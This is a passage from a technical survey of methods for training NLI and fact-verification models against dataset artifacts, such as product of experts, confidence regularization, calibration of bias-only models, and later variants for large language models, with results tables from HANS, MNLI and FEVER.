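A different problem with HANS is that scores vary widely between training runs of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the non-entailment pairs in the lexical-overlap part of HANS, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

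McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well and that each run finds one of them by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the runs that handle lexical overlap and the runs that fail on it lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

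With 30,000 pairs, one might expect such variation to average out. Zhou and colleagues explain why it doesn't by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy between runs into two parts:

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

N is the number of examples, and Cᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from each prediction varying by itself, and the second from predictions varying together. Over ten runs of BERT, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.51 points. If the predictions had varied independently, it would have been 0.10. HANS pairs from the same template are so similar that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, which makes the test far less precise than one with the same number of independent examples. On SNLI-hard, which has human-written pairs, the standard deviation was only 0.40.

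Lexical-overlap non-entailments make up a sixth of HANS, so a 12-point spread there adds about 2 points to the spread of the total score. A 4-point gain between two single runs could easily be luck, but most of the papers averaged several runs, which reduces the noise. The table shows each gain on HANS divided by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/n), where s₁ and s₂ are the published standard deviations and n is the number of runs per method.

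| Method | Paper | Runs | Ordinary | With method | Gain / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 4 | 61.9 ± 1.9 | 66.3 ± 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 4 | 61.9 ± 1.9 | 69.3 ± 0.2 | 7.7 |
| Product | Utama and colleagues | 5 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Learned-mixin | Utama and colleagues | 5 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 3.2 |
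| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 5 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 11.0 |

The ratios are rough with so few runs, but chance is unlikely to produce a ratio above 3, so the random seed does not explain these gains. It could explain smaller ones, such as the 1.6 points that learned-mixin without the penalty gained in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Averaging over seeds also does not guarantee that another group will get the same result. Modarressi and colleagues got a much smaller gain when they reran the product.

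### A hypothesis-only model that helps with word overlap

The largest published gain on any part of HANS is also the hardest to explain, because it came from training against a hypothesis-only model, which has no information about word overlap. When He and colleagues trained BERT this way with DRiFt, its F1 score for non-entailment on lexical overlap rose from 7.8 to 79.8. Since the two classes are equally large, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 4% before and 69% after. Training against a bias-only model with overlap features raised the F1 score only to 70.9. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model, using product of experts, and its overall accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 61.88% to 60.43%.

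The results differ partly because the baselines did. On lexical-overlap non-entailments, ordinary BERT scored about 4% in He and colleagues' experiment, just below the worst of the 100 runs, and 49% in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues', near the best. An unusually poor baseline could explain much of He and colleagues' 65-point rise, but not all of it, because the 69% they reached is higher than any of the 100 runs.

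Training length may explain more of DRiFt's gain on HANS, since He and colleagues trained BERT for 8 epochs with DRiFt but only 4 without it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) show that longer training alone improves accuracy on HANS. They fine-tuned ordinary BERT for up to 20 epochs, and it reached 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about 3 epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

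The reason appears to be the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailments in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The HANS paper reports only 261, presumably because the two groups counted differently. BERT learns such pairs slowly. Its loss on non-entailments with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailments with the highest overlap, which made up 6.4% of the training data, accuracy on HANS dropped almost to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not reduce accuracy.

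The pattern across the three parts of HANS fits this explanation. About 85% of the 727 pairs are lexical-overlap pairs, so longer training should help most on that part of HANS. The table shows accuracy for both classes together, with He and colleagues' figures calculated from their F1 scores.

| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 epochs (He and colleagues) | 52 | 50 | 53 |
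| DRiFt, hypothesis-only, 8 epochs (He and colleagues) | 83 | 56 | 63 |
| Ordinary, up to 20 epochs (Tu and colleagues) | 76 | 53 | 59 |

Longer ordinary training produces most of DRiFt's improvement, in the same proportions. The two papers share an author, He He, and use the same implementation of BERT, so the comparison is closer than most. A hypothesis-only model cannot single out the high-overlap pairs, so many of them should keep a large gradient under DRiFt. Training for 8 epochs gives the main model twice as many passes over them.

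Training length is still only a conjectured explanation for the gain. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which is to train BERT with and without DRiFt for the same number of epochs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' ordinary BERT reached 49% on lexical-overlap non-entailments after only 3 epochs, so something else differs between the two setups.

The conjecture does not apply to every gain on HANS. When the bias-only model used overlap features, the gains from Utama and colleagues' product-of-experts and confidence regularization were almost entirely on subsequences and constituents. Only about 110 of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are for these two parts, and longer ordinary training helped little on either part. These gains are therefore better evidence that training against a bias-only model does something that longer training would not.

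### Two figures for one test

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 66.25% for the product of experts on FEVER-Symmetric, while Utama and colleagues report 61.7%. Their ordinary BERT models scored close to each other, at 56.5% and 57.9% respectively, so the baseline does not explain the gap this time. Utama and colleagues averaged their result over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give no standard deviation, but their result is higher by three times that amount, so a lucky run is a possible but unlikely explanation.

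The bias-only models are a more plausible cause. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues put a small classifier on top of BERT's encoding of the claim and trained it together with the main model. Utama and colleagues trained their classifier beforehand, on a single vector that keeps the largest value in each dimension of the claim's word vectors and so discards word order. A classifier that uses BERT's encoding can probably detect more of the give-away wording. Modarressi and colleagues gained 7.8 points when they reran Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' code, which also suggests that the larger gain comes from the setup. But no experiment has changed the bias-only model alone, so this explanation is unconfirmed too.

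### What a gain on one artifact shows

Even a gain that appears in every rerun may be evidence of only a narrow improvement, because the bias-only model and the challenge set often come from the same description of the artifact. The first three features in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' overlap-based model encode the three shortcuts that HANS tests. Clark and colleagues' bias-only models for VQA-CP and Adversarial SQuAD also match how those test sets were built.

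This is more legitimate than tuning on the test set, because the bias-only model learns only from training data and the approach assumes that someone knows the artifact. Clark and colleagues point out that adding training examples similar to HANS or Adversarial SQuAD would solve these tests easily, and that they aimed to improve using only general knowledge of the shortcut. A gain then shows that the main model relies less on that shortcut, as the method intends, but it is little evidence that the model understands sentences better in general. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, training against one of MNLI's two artifacts did little or nothing against the other.

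The gains also do not single out the bias-only model as their cause, since other changes to training produce gains of similar size:

- Tu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI together with SNLI, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS. Its accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, with a loss of 0.8 points on MNLI.
- *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) continued BERT's training on the examples that a bag-of-words classifier had learned and then forgotten. This gave 70.5% on HANS, more than the same procedure achieved with a classifier designed around HANS.
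- Distillation from an ordinary teacher, without a bias-only model, gained 3.3 points in Utama and colleagues' experiments.

HANS may be easy to improve on. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90%. The sentences in HANS average 9 words and come from a few templates, while those in PAWS average 21 words and have more complex grammar. Tu and colleagues warn that accuracy on a set covering one kind of change in the data may not predict accuracy on another kind.

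The best evidence for a broader benefit is the transfer experiment, in which the models that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained on SNLI with the correction beat ordinary training on all ten target datasets outside MNLI. Nobody had built these datasets around SNLI's artifacts, so a match between the bias-only model and the test cannot explain the result. They tuned the strength of the correction on each target's development data, which they argue was necessary because the targets contain different amounts of SNLI's artifacts. The experiment therefore needed labeled examples from each new source, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Mikula and colleagues found the opposite in question answering, where training against SQuAD's artifacts lowered performance on other datasets.

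Lyu and colleagues found that word overlap became easier to detect in BERT's internal representation after confidence regularization. This suggests that the main model can improve its score on HANS while still encoding the artifact.

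## 2021 to 2023: how good the bias-only model has to be

Most of the experiments so far compared training methods and took the bias-only model as given. But the main model learns about the artifact only through the bias-only model's probabilities, so any error in them changes what it learns. Several papers from 2021 to 2023 therefore examined how accurate the bias-only model's probabilities are, how large the model should be, what input it should receive and which examples it needs.

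### Probabilities that are too high or too low

If the artifact a and the remaining content r are again independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, a main model trained with the product of experts converges to

p*(k | x) ∝ P(k | r) · P(k | a) / b(k)

If the bias-only model is accurate, b(k) equals P(k | a) and the main model captures only the content. Otherwise, the main model also captures the ratio P(k | a) / b(k).

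In the earlier example, contradiction is the correct label for 90% of hypotheses containing "not". The table shows how the probability the main model ends up giving contradiction depends on the bias-only model's probability for it. In the middle column, the probabilities based on content are 0.60 for entailment and 0.20 for each of the other labels. In the last column, they are 0.60 for contradiction and 0.20 for each of the others.

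| Bias-only model's probability for contradiction | Content favors entailment | Content favors contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (underconfident) | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 (accurate) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 (overconfident) | 0.04 | 0.22 |

An overconfident bias-only model makes the main model overcorrect. If the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.98, the leftover ratio is 0.92 for contradiction but 5 for each of the other labels, so the main model predicts another label even when the content supports contradiction. This lowers accuracy on both ordinary data and challenge sets. An underconfident bias-only model leaves part of the artifact in place. If it gives contradiction a probability of 0.70, the main model still ranks contradiction first when the content favors entailment.

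The error also affects the other methods, though not to the same degree. If b rises from 0.90 to 0.98, example reweighting with γ = 1 cuts the weight of a contradiction from 0.10 to 0.02. Of 100 pairs with "not", the 90 contradictions carry about 15% of the total weight instead of 49%, and the word becomes evidence against contradiction. Confidence regularization is affected less, because flattening never changes the order of the teacher's labels. In the earlier example, the soft label for contradiction falls only from 0.42 to 0.35. Learned-mixin can partly compensate by adjusting its weight g(x).

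### Calibrating the bias-only model first

Xiong and colleagues turned this into a theorem for two equally common labels. They group inputs to which the bias-only model assigns the same probability for a label, and define the calibration error as the difference between that probability and the label's true share of the group. Debiasing succeeds on an input if the main model gives the answer that follows from the content alone. They prove that once the calibration error passes a threshold, the success rate falls as the error grows.

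The threshold depends on how clearly the content determines the label. Suppose the true probability of one of two labels, given the artifact, is 0.90. If the content always favors one label by at least 9 to 1, the bias-only model's probability can be between 0.50 and 0.988 without changing any of the main model's answers. If the content may favor a label by only 1.5 to 1, the safe range shrinks to between 0.857 and 0.931. Xiong and colleagues expect the range to be narrow for language tasks, because people often disagree about whether one sentence entails another. They suggest this may explain why calibration gave less consistent gains in their experiments on images, where the correct label is rarely in dispute.

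A second theorem shows that, with two labels, the main model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the whole input justifies. Calibrating an overconfident bias-only model should therefore raise in-distribution accuracy, and calibrating an underconfident one should lower it.

Xiong and colleagues proposed calibrating the bias-only model after training it and before using it, and they tried two standard methods. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one learned number, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the model's answers. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the log probabilities, so it can correct each label differently and can also change the answers.

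The table gives their results for the product of experts with BERT. Each cell lists the value without calibration, with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration. The calibration error is a percentage, measured for each label separately and then averaged.

| Bias-only model | Its calibration error | Challenge set | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | 7.1 / 6.2 / 1.7 | FEVER-Symmetric: 62.0 / 63.3 / 65.9 | 84.0 / 82.0 / 87.1 |
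| Overlap-based | 9.8 / 7.7 / 4.5 | HANS: 68.1 / 69.1 / 70.7 | 82.8 / 83.9 / 84.1 |
| Hypothesis-only | 3.0 / 2.4 / 0.9 | MNLI-hard: 79.4 / 79.6 / 79.4 | 83.2 / 82.9 / 82.7 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 7.4 / 3.1 / 1.5 | HANS: 69.0 / 69.9 / 70.7 | 80.7 / 82.1 / 82.3 |

The results on ordinary MNLI data follow the second theorem. Calibration raised accuracy with the overlap-based model and the briefly trained BERT, which were overconfident, and lowered it slightly with the hypothesis-only model, which was underconfident. Ordinary training reached 84.2%. With the overlap-based model, the product scored 1.4 points below that before calibration and 0.1 points below it afterward, so most of the shortfall seems to have come from overcorrection. The ordinary FEVER figures are harder to interpret because label proportions differ between the training and development data.

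Dirichlet calibration gives larger gains on the challenge sets than temperature scaling, but better calibration may not be the only reason. Dirichlet calibration also raised the overlap-based model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, and the claim-only model's from 60.6% to 62.7%. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, so it isolates the effect of calibration better. Its gains on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are only about a point, close to the variation between runs, but it also removed less of the calibration error, so its results are a weak test of what full calibration could do.

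Learned-mixin did worse on HANS after calibration, falling from 65.5% to 62.7% with the Dirichlet method. The theorems do not cover learned-mixin because it rescales the bias-only model's probabilities itself, so the best bias-only model for it may not be a calibrated one.

Utama and colleagues, who introduced the briefly trained BERT, wanted it to be overconfident. They chose the amount of training so that the model was right on 60 to 70% of unseen training examples but gave more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. They reasoned that a less confident model would hardly distinguish the examples that fit an artifact from the rest. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the model was too confident for the product of experts, since calibrating it improved accuracy on both MNLI and HANS.

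Calibration of the bias-only model may also explain at least part of the gap on FEVER-Symmetric between Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts (66.25%) and Utama and colleagues' (61.7%). Xiong and colleagues used the same kind of claim-only model as Utama and colleagues and closely reproduced their result. With Dirichlet calibration, they came within half a point of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' result.

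### Too weak or too strong

A bias-only model that is too simple may miss the artifact, while one that is too powerful learns the task itself, as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer found in 2020. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same size of bias-only model works for every artifact.

For each artifact, they trained bias-only models on just the training examples that contain it, such as pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. These models were logistic regression, or a small neural network for FEVER, and five sizes of BERT. The main model was always BERT-base, the largest of the five, and the method was always the product. They tested on examples that contain the artifact but don't have the label it suggests. The table shows accuracy on those examples for three artifacts in MNLI.

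| Bias-only model | Hypothesis words all in premise | Hypothesis an unbroken run of the premise | Negation in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.6 | 14.4 | 77.2 |
| Logistic regression | 38.9 | 26.5 | 77.7 |
| BERT-tiny | 45.3 | 29.5 | 77.1 |
| BERT-mini | 43.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 |
| BERT-small | 40.7 | 30.7 | 73.3 |
| BERT-medium | 36.8 | 27.1 | 72.4 |
| BERT-base | 37.8 | 29.9 | 60.8 |

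Logistic regression was the usual bias-only model for word overlap, but it captures too little. BERT-tiny gains 6 points more on the first artifact, and BERT-mini gains 7 more on the second. The standard deviations in these two columns are often 3 to 5 points over three runs, so the order of neighboring model sizes means little. On negation, no bias-only model helps noticeably, and the larger ones lower accuracy. BERT-base lowers it by 16 points, probably because it learns to solve these pairs from their content and leaves the main model little to learn from them.

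The order is different for the claim-only artifact in FEVER, where BERT-base gave the best result, 89.8%, compared with 87.8% for the small neural network and 82.5% for ordinary training. Size may be less of a risk here because even a large model cannot compare the claim with the evidence if it relies on the claim alone.

*Learning from others' mistakes* reports the most extreme case of a bias-only model that learns the task itself. Its bias-only models read the whole input and had between 4 and 41 million parameters. When trained against the largest, the main model got 97% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right, but only 3% of the entailment pairs and 28% of ordinary MNLI examples, which is below chance for MNLI.

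Too much capacity in the bias-only model does more harm when its calibration is also poor, because the main model's accuracy can then fall below chance. If the bias-only model learned the task perfectly and gave exactly the true probabilities, dividing the true probabilities by its predictions would leave a uniform distribution, and the main model would guess. Suppose instead that the whole input gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while an overconfident bias-only model gives entailment 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. Dividing and rescaling leaves entailment with 0.08 and the others with 0.46 each, so the main model learns to avoid the correct answer.

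Zhao and colleagues also combined the best bias-only models for several artifacts. This raised the product's accuracy on HANS to 70.6%, from 67.1% with logistic regression, and about matched confidence regularization (70.5%). But accuracy on ordinary MNLI was 81.5%, more than 3 points below confidence regularization. Training against negation alone with BERT-tiny lowered accuracy on HANS, which does not test negation, from 63.1% to 59.9%.

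On FEVER-Symmetric, the combination reached 69.1%, compared with 59.9% for the product with the small network. The 69.1% figure deserves some caution because accuracy on ordinary FEVER data also rose, from 86.1% to 93.3%. Removing an artifact should not produce such a rise, and the paper does not explain it. A more general drawback is that the method for choosing a size needs labeled examples that contradict the artifact, because it compares accuracy on them.

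### Words that belong to the task

Researchers usually restrict the bias-only model's input to keep it from learning the task, but the same words often carry both artifacts and meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that researchers had treated as one. The name of a film's director may predict whether a review is positive, but replacing the name doesn't change the correct label. A negation word, however, can be necessary to determine the label. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", but a reader who couldn't see the word "not" would be unable to tell whether the sentences contradict each other.

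They define the distinction with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. Both probabilities are low for the director's name. Negation and word overlap have a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so even a perfect model has to use them together with the rest of the input.

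In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, removing such a necessary feature from a model's internal representation considerably reduced its accuracy, which is consistent with the poor results of the early adversarial methods. It also helps explain Lyu and colleagues' finding. A model can stop predicting entailment from word overlap alone and still represent the overlap clearly, because it needs the information.

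A bias-only model's input contains a word but not what the word means in context. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* gives an MNLI example with "never worked" in the hypothesis. The bias-only model predicts contradiction mostly from "never", while an ordinary main model also uses "worked" in both sentences. Because the bias-only model is right, multiplying the two models' predictions reduces the gradient from this example, even though examples like it show how negation works.

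### Corrupting the input on purpose

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, identify what the task requires rather than where the artifact is. They destroy the required part of the input and train the bias-only model on the remainder. If the model still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using artifacts.

Puli and colleagues first prove that some outside knowledge is unavoidable. For any learning algorithm, there is a set of related data distributions on which some predictor is 90% accurate, but the algorithm, trained on one of them, does no better than chance on another. The proof uses two such sets in which the artifact and the content swap roles. The sets share one distribution, and training data drawn from it cannot be used to tell which set is the right one. In 2019, He and colleagues had argued that someone has to identify the artifact. Puli and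 colleagues show that knowledge of the task can be used instead.

For natural language inference, they use two corruptions. The first cuts each sentence into runs of n words and shuffles them, which destroys much of the word order but keeps the words the sentences share. Shuffling can turn "Jon speaks but Bob does not" into "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which no longer entails "Jon speaks". The second hides the premise, which produces the familiar hypothesis-only model.

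A corrupted input T(x) can fully replace the known artifact a under two conditions, where ⟂ means "is independent of":

- T(x) ⟂ r | a: apart from what the artifact reveals, the corrupted input contains no information about the content r.
- y ⟂ a | T(x): once one has the corrupted input, knowing the artifact does not help to predict the label y.

Together they imply that a bias-only model trained on T(x) gives the same probabilities as one trained on the artifact itself. If the conditions hold only roughly, weighting the training examples by the inverse of the bias-only model's probability, 1/b, gives a distribution close to the ideal one, in which the artifact and the label are independent. The total difference between the two distributions is at most

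m · ε

Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities that the two bias-only models give the correct label, and m is a bound on the root mean square of 1/b. When a bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, 1/b is 100, so overconfidence raises m and weakens the guarantee.

Nobody can measure ε without knowing the artifact, so in practice the conditions remain an assumption. Shuffling keeps the individual words, many of which carry meaning, and hiding the premise keeps the meaning of the hypothesis. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the main model learns to ignore any content that survives the corruption, which lowers its accuracy, and that it continues to rely on the artifact if the corruption destroys it. With the product of experts, a corruption that destroys everything does no harm because training is then ordinary.

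They tested the idea on HANS with BERT, averaging over four runs:

| Input of the bias-only model | Product | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known overlap features | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| Shuffled runs of three words | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 64.5 | 65.2 |

Ordinary training gave 63.6%. Shuffling the input worked about as well as using features designed around HANS, while hiding the premise helped less because it also hides the overlap. The figures in the first row match those Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had published, so they probably come from different training runs. Puli and colleagues chose the length of the shuffled runs using 1,000 HANS examples, though every length they tried beat ordinary training.

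Another of their experiments compares corrupted input directly with full input, using a method called Just Train Twice. The method trains a first model in the ordinary way, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. They divided MNLI into groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and measured accuracy on the worst group. It was 67.9% with ordinary training, 71.3% when the first model read the full input and 74.3% when it read shuffled words. Average accuracy was 82.4% with ordinary training, 79.1% with the full input and 79.7% with shuffled words. Keeping more of the task out of the first model therefore improved worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy relative to the full-input version.

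When nobody has identified the artifact, a small or briefly trained network can serve as the bias-only model, on the assumption that such networks learn artifacts before they learn the task. *Learning from others' mistakes* examined the 1,000 most confident errors of its small model and found that most involved a negation or high word overlap, so the model had learned the two artifacts that researchers already knew about. But with this method, researchers don't know what the main model is being trained to avoid, and that may include part of the task.

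### Amplifying the artifact

He and colleagues' experiment with planted labels showed that even an ideal bias-only model is of little use if the training data contains no examples that it gets wrong. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) examined this situation by making artifacts stronger instead of weaker. Reif and Schwartz argue that filtering or balancing a dataset never removes every artifact, and that the subtle ones that remain are hard to track. If the training data consists mostly of examples that fit the artifacts and the test data only of exceptions, a model succeeds only if it has learned something other than the artifacts. They propose this as a way to test models and explicitly do not recommend collecting such data on purpose.

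They divided existing datasets in three ways. The most damaging method first groups similar examples. Within each group, examples with the most common label count as fitting an artifact, and the rest count as exceptions. For MNLI, removing the exceptions leaves 79% of the training data. RoBERTa-large trained on this remaining data scored 50.5% on the exceptions in the evaluation data, compared with 71.9% after training on all the data or on a random 79%. On non-entailment pairs in HANS, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 2.9%. Ordinary MNLI accuracy fell only from 90.4% to about 88%, averaged over the three ways of dividing the data, which gave little indication of these larger drops.

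Reif and Schwartz then applied example reweighting to the amplified data, with Utama and colleagues' briefly trained model as the bias-only model. Accuracy on the exceptions rose from 50.5% to 50.7% on MNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% on Quora Question Pairs. Restoring 20% of the removed exceptions helped far more, closing about half of the gap to training on the full data.

Amplified data might still be useful for training the bias-only model alone, while the main model learns from the full dataset. Reif and Schwartz did not try this, but Zhao and colleagues did something similar for FEVER, training the claim-only model on claims that a classifier could already label without evidence. However, this kind of training can make the bias-only model overconfident. If the 10 exceptions are removed from the 100 pairs with "not", a bias-only model trained on the other 90 will give contradiction a probability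 close to 1, when the correct value for the full data is 0.90. Zhao and colleagues observed that overconfident bias-only models can lower in-distribution accuracy, so a model trained this way would need recalibrating on the full data before use.

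## 2022 to 2026: later variants and larger language models

Most of the results so far come from BERT models fine-tuned to choose among two or three labels. From 2022 on, some groups kept refining the methods on small models like BERT, while most of the field moved to far larger models that generate text.

### Pushing apart examples that share an artifact

Lyu and colleagues had found that the older methods leave artifacts easy to detect in BERT's internal representation. Their own method, debiasing contrastive learning, works on the representation directly. Contrastive learning trains a network to place some examples close together and others far apart, and here the bias-only model helps to choose the examples:

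- Positives have the same label as the current example but differ from it as much as possible. They come from the training examples on which the bias-only model is wrong with a probability of at least 0.6.
- Negatives have a different label. They always include the one that looks most similar to the bias-only model.

An ordinary entailment therefore moves towards an entailment with "not" in its hypothesis, and away from a contradiction that looks like it on the surface. If h is the example's representation, h⁺ a positive's and h⁻ a negative's, the contrastive loss for one positive is

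−log [exp(h · h⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(h · h⁻ / τ)]

where the sum runs over the negatives and τ is 0.04. The total loss is 0.9 times the ordinary cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the contrastive loss.

The comparison with older methods is unusually fair because every method used the same main model, bias-only model and number of epochs. The table gives the contrastive method's accuracy, with its standard deviation, and its lead in percentage points.

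| Test data | Contrastive method | Lead over product | Lead over confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.19 ± 0.17 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| HANS | 68.30 ± 0.85 | 1.03 | 3.41 |
| SNLI | 90.64 ± 0.33 | 6.95 | 0.08 |
| Scramble Test | 86.40 ± 4.64 | 6.89 | 3.19 |
| FEVER | 87.12 ± 0.34 | 4.89 | 1.81 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 63.27 ± 1.62 | 1.08 | 3.58 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 68.45 ± 1.09 | 1.09 | 3.70 |

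The method keeps the accuracy of ordinary training on all three ordinary datasets, where it leads the product by far more than the variation between runs. On HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, it leads the product by only about one standard deviation and confidence regularization by at least two.

The small lead on HANS also depends on the threshold of 0.6. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, accuracy was 67.1%, 66.8% and 64.9%, all below the product's 67.3%. The product has no such threshold to tune. The bias-only model still clearly helps. When Lyu and colleagues chose the positives and negatives without it, accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary training.

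The method changed the model's representation less than its aim suggests. After training with it, a small classifier could still detect word overlap from the representation with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 88.8% after ordinary training.

### Masking the words that decide the answer

*DBR*, from February 2025, starts from the idea that a prediction should hardly change when the words that carry the artifact disappear. The method has four steps:

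1. Fine-tune an ordinary BERT and estimate how much each word contributes to the probability of the correct label. The top three words in each example are the suspected artifact.
2. Train a small bias-only model to predict the label from those three words.
3. Mask the three words at random, with a higher probability the more confident the bias-only model is.
4. Train the main model with an added penalty for changing its prediction when the words are masked:

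L = cross-entropy + λ · JSD(p_original, p_masked)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. λ is 1.5 for MNLI and Quora Question Pairs and 3 for FEVER.

BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%. Its accuracy also rose from 77.0% to 78.8% on MNLI-hard and from 55.1% to 59.2% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. On PAWS the method reached 41.8%, well below the 57.4% listed for example reweighting, but it lost only 0.3 points on ordinary Quora pairs, while reweighting lost 5.8.

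These figures do not show an advance over the older methods. *DBR* copies its figures for reweighting, the product, and confidence regularization, and gives no standard deviations. Its 68.6% on HANS equals the copied figure for reweighting. Confidence regularization with overlap features had already reached 69.1% in 2020, also without losing accuracy on MNLI. *DBR* also trains its main model for 12 epochs, which alone can improve accuracy on HANS.

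The bias-only model predicts the MNLI label from three words with 97% accuracy, while a model given the whole hypothesis gets little more than half right. This is probably because the first step uses the correct label to pick the three words, so the choice of words reveals the label. If so, the bias-only model's high confidence is weak evidence that an example contains an artifact.

### Example weights under another name

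The April 2026 study *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* used ELECTRA-small, a network with 14 million parameters, on SNLI. Despite its title, the study's method is example reweighting. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but this could be chance, since it is a difference of about 20 test examples between single runs.

The training overhead is negligible. Ordinary training took 3.2 hours on one graphics card, while the weighted training took 3.0 hours and the hypothesis-only model another 0.2.

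The evidence for a benefit is weak. On 150 SNLI test pairs with both a negation and high word overlap, accuracy was 82.7% with the weights and 78.9% without, a gap of about six pairs. The study does not compare its method with those of 2019 and 2020, and its graph of different weighting strengths shows simulated results. Its numbers are also inconsistent. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy is given as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, and the published weights for two kinds of example differ by a factor of 8.8, while the formula gives 3.5.

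### When the main model generates text

A generative language model can be used as a classifier, for example by adding a classification layer. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) does this with Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The layer takes the model's representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) and outputs three logits, so the 2019 losses apply unchanged.

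The other option is to prompt the model to answer with one word and rescale its scores for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" into probabilities p(k), ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The score of a label with several tokens is the sum of their log probabilities. The product with the bias-only model then works as before, but its loss trains only the relative probabilities of the label words, so it doesn't train the model to answer with one of them.

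Open-ended answers are much harder to handle, because rescaling the product would require summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Hinton had to avoid the same kind of sum in 2002.

Taking a separate product for each token makes the sum manageable but creates a new problem. The bias-only model needs the answer so far as input to predict the next token, and it can then predict much of the rest from grammar and common phrases. Suppose an answer has reached "the United" and the true probability of "States" is 0.95. A bias-only model can match the true probabilities without the question as input. Dividing the true probabilities by the bias-only model's then leaves all 50,000 tokens equally likely, so the main model would unlearn ordinary English along with the artifact. This is an extreme case of a bias-only model that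 has learned part of the task.

Open-ended questions also have many acceptable answers, and the artifacts in such data tend to be properties of the whole answer, such as its length. These methods fit reward models more naturally, because choosing between two finished answers again involves only a small set of labels.

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a large text-generating model itself against a bias-only model. *DBR* leaves Llama-2 and Mistral to future work. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal with a different method. They had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, then rewrite it to reach a wrong answer by relying on a named shortcut, such as word overlap. The rewritten reasoning replaces the bias-only model because it is an example of reasoning that follows the artifact.

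Training then favors the good reasoning r⁺ over the bad reasoning r⁻. The margin Δ is 0.1 times the difference between their average log probabilities per token, and the loss is

L = −0.7 log σ(Δ) + 0.3 max(0, 1 − Δ)²

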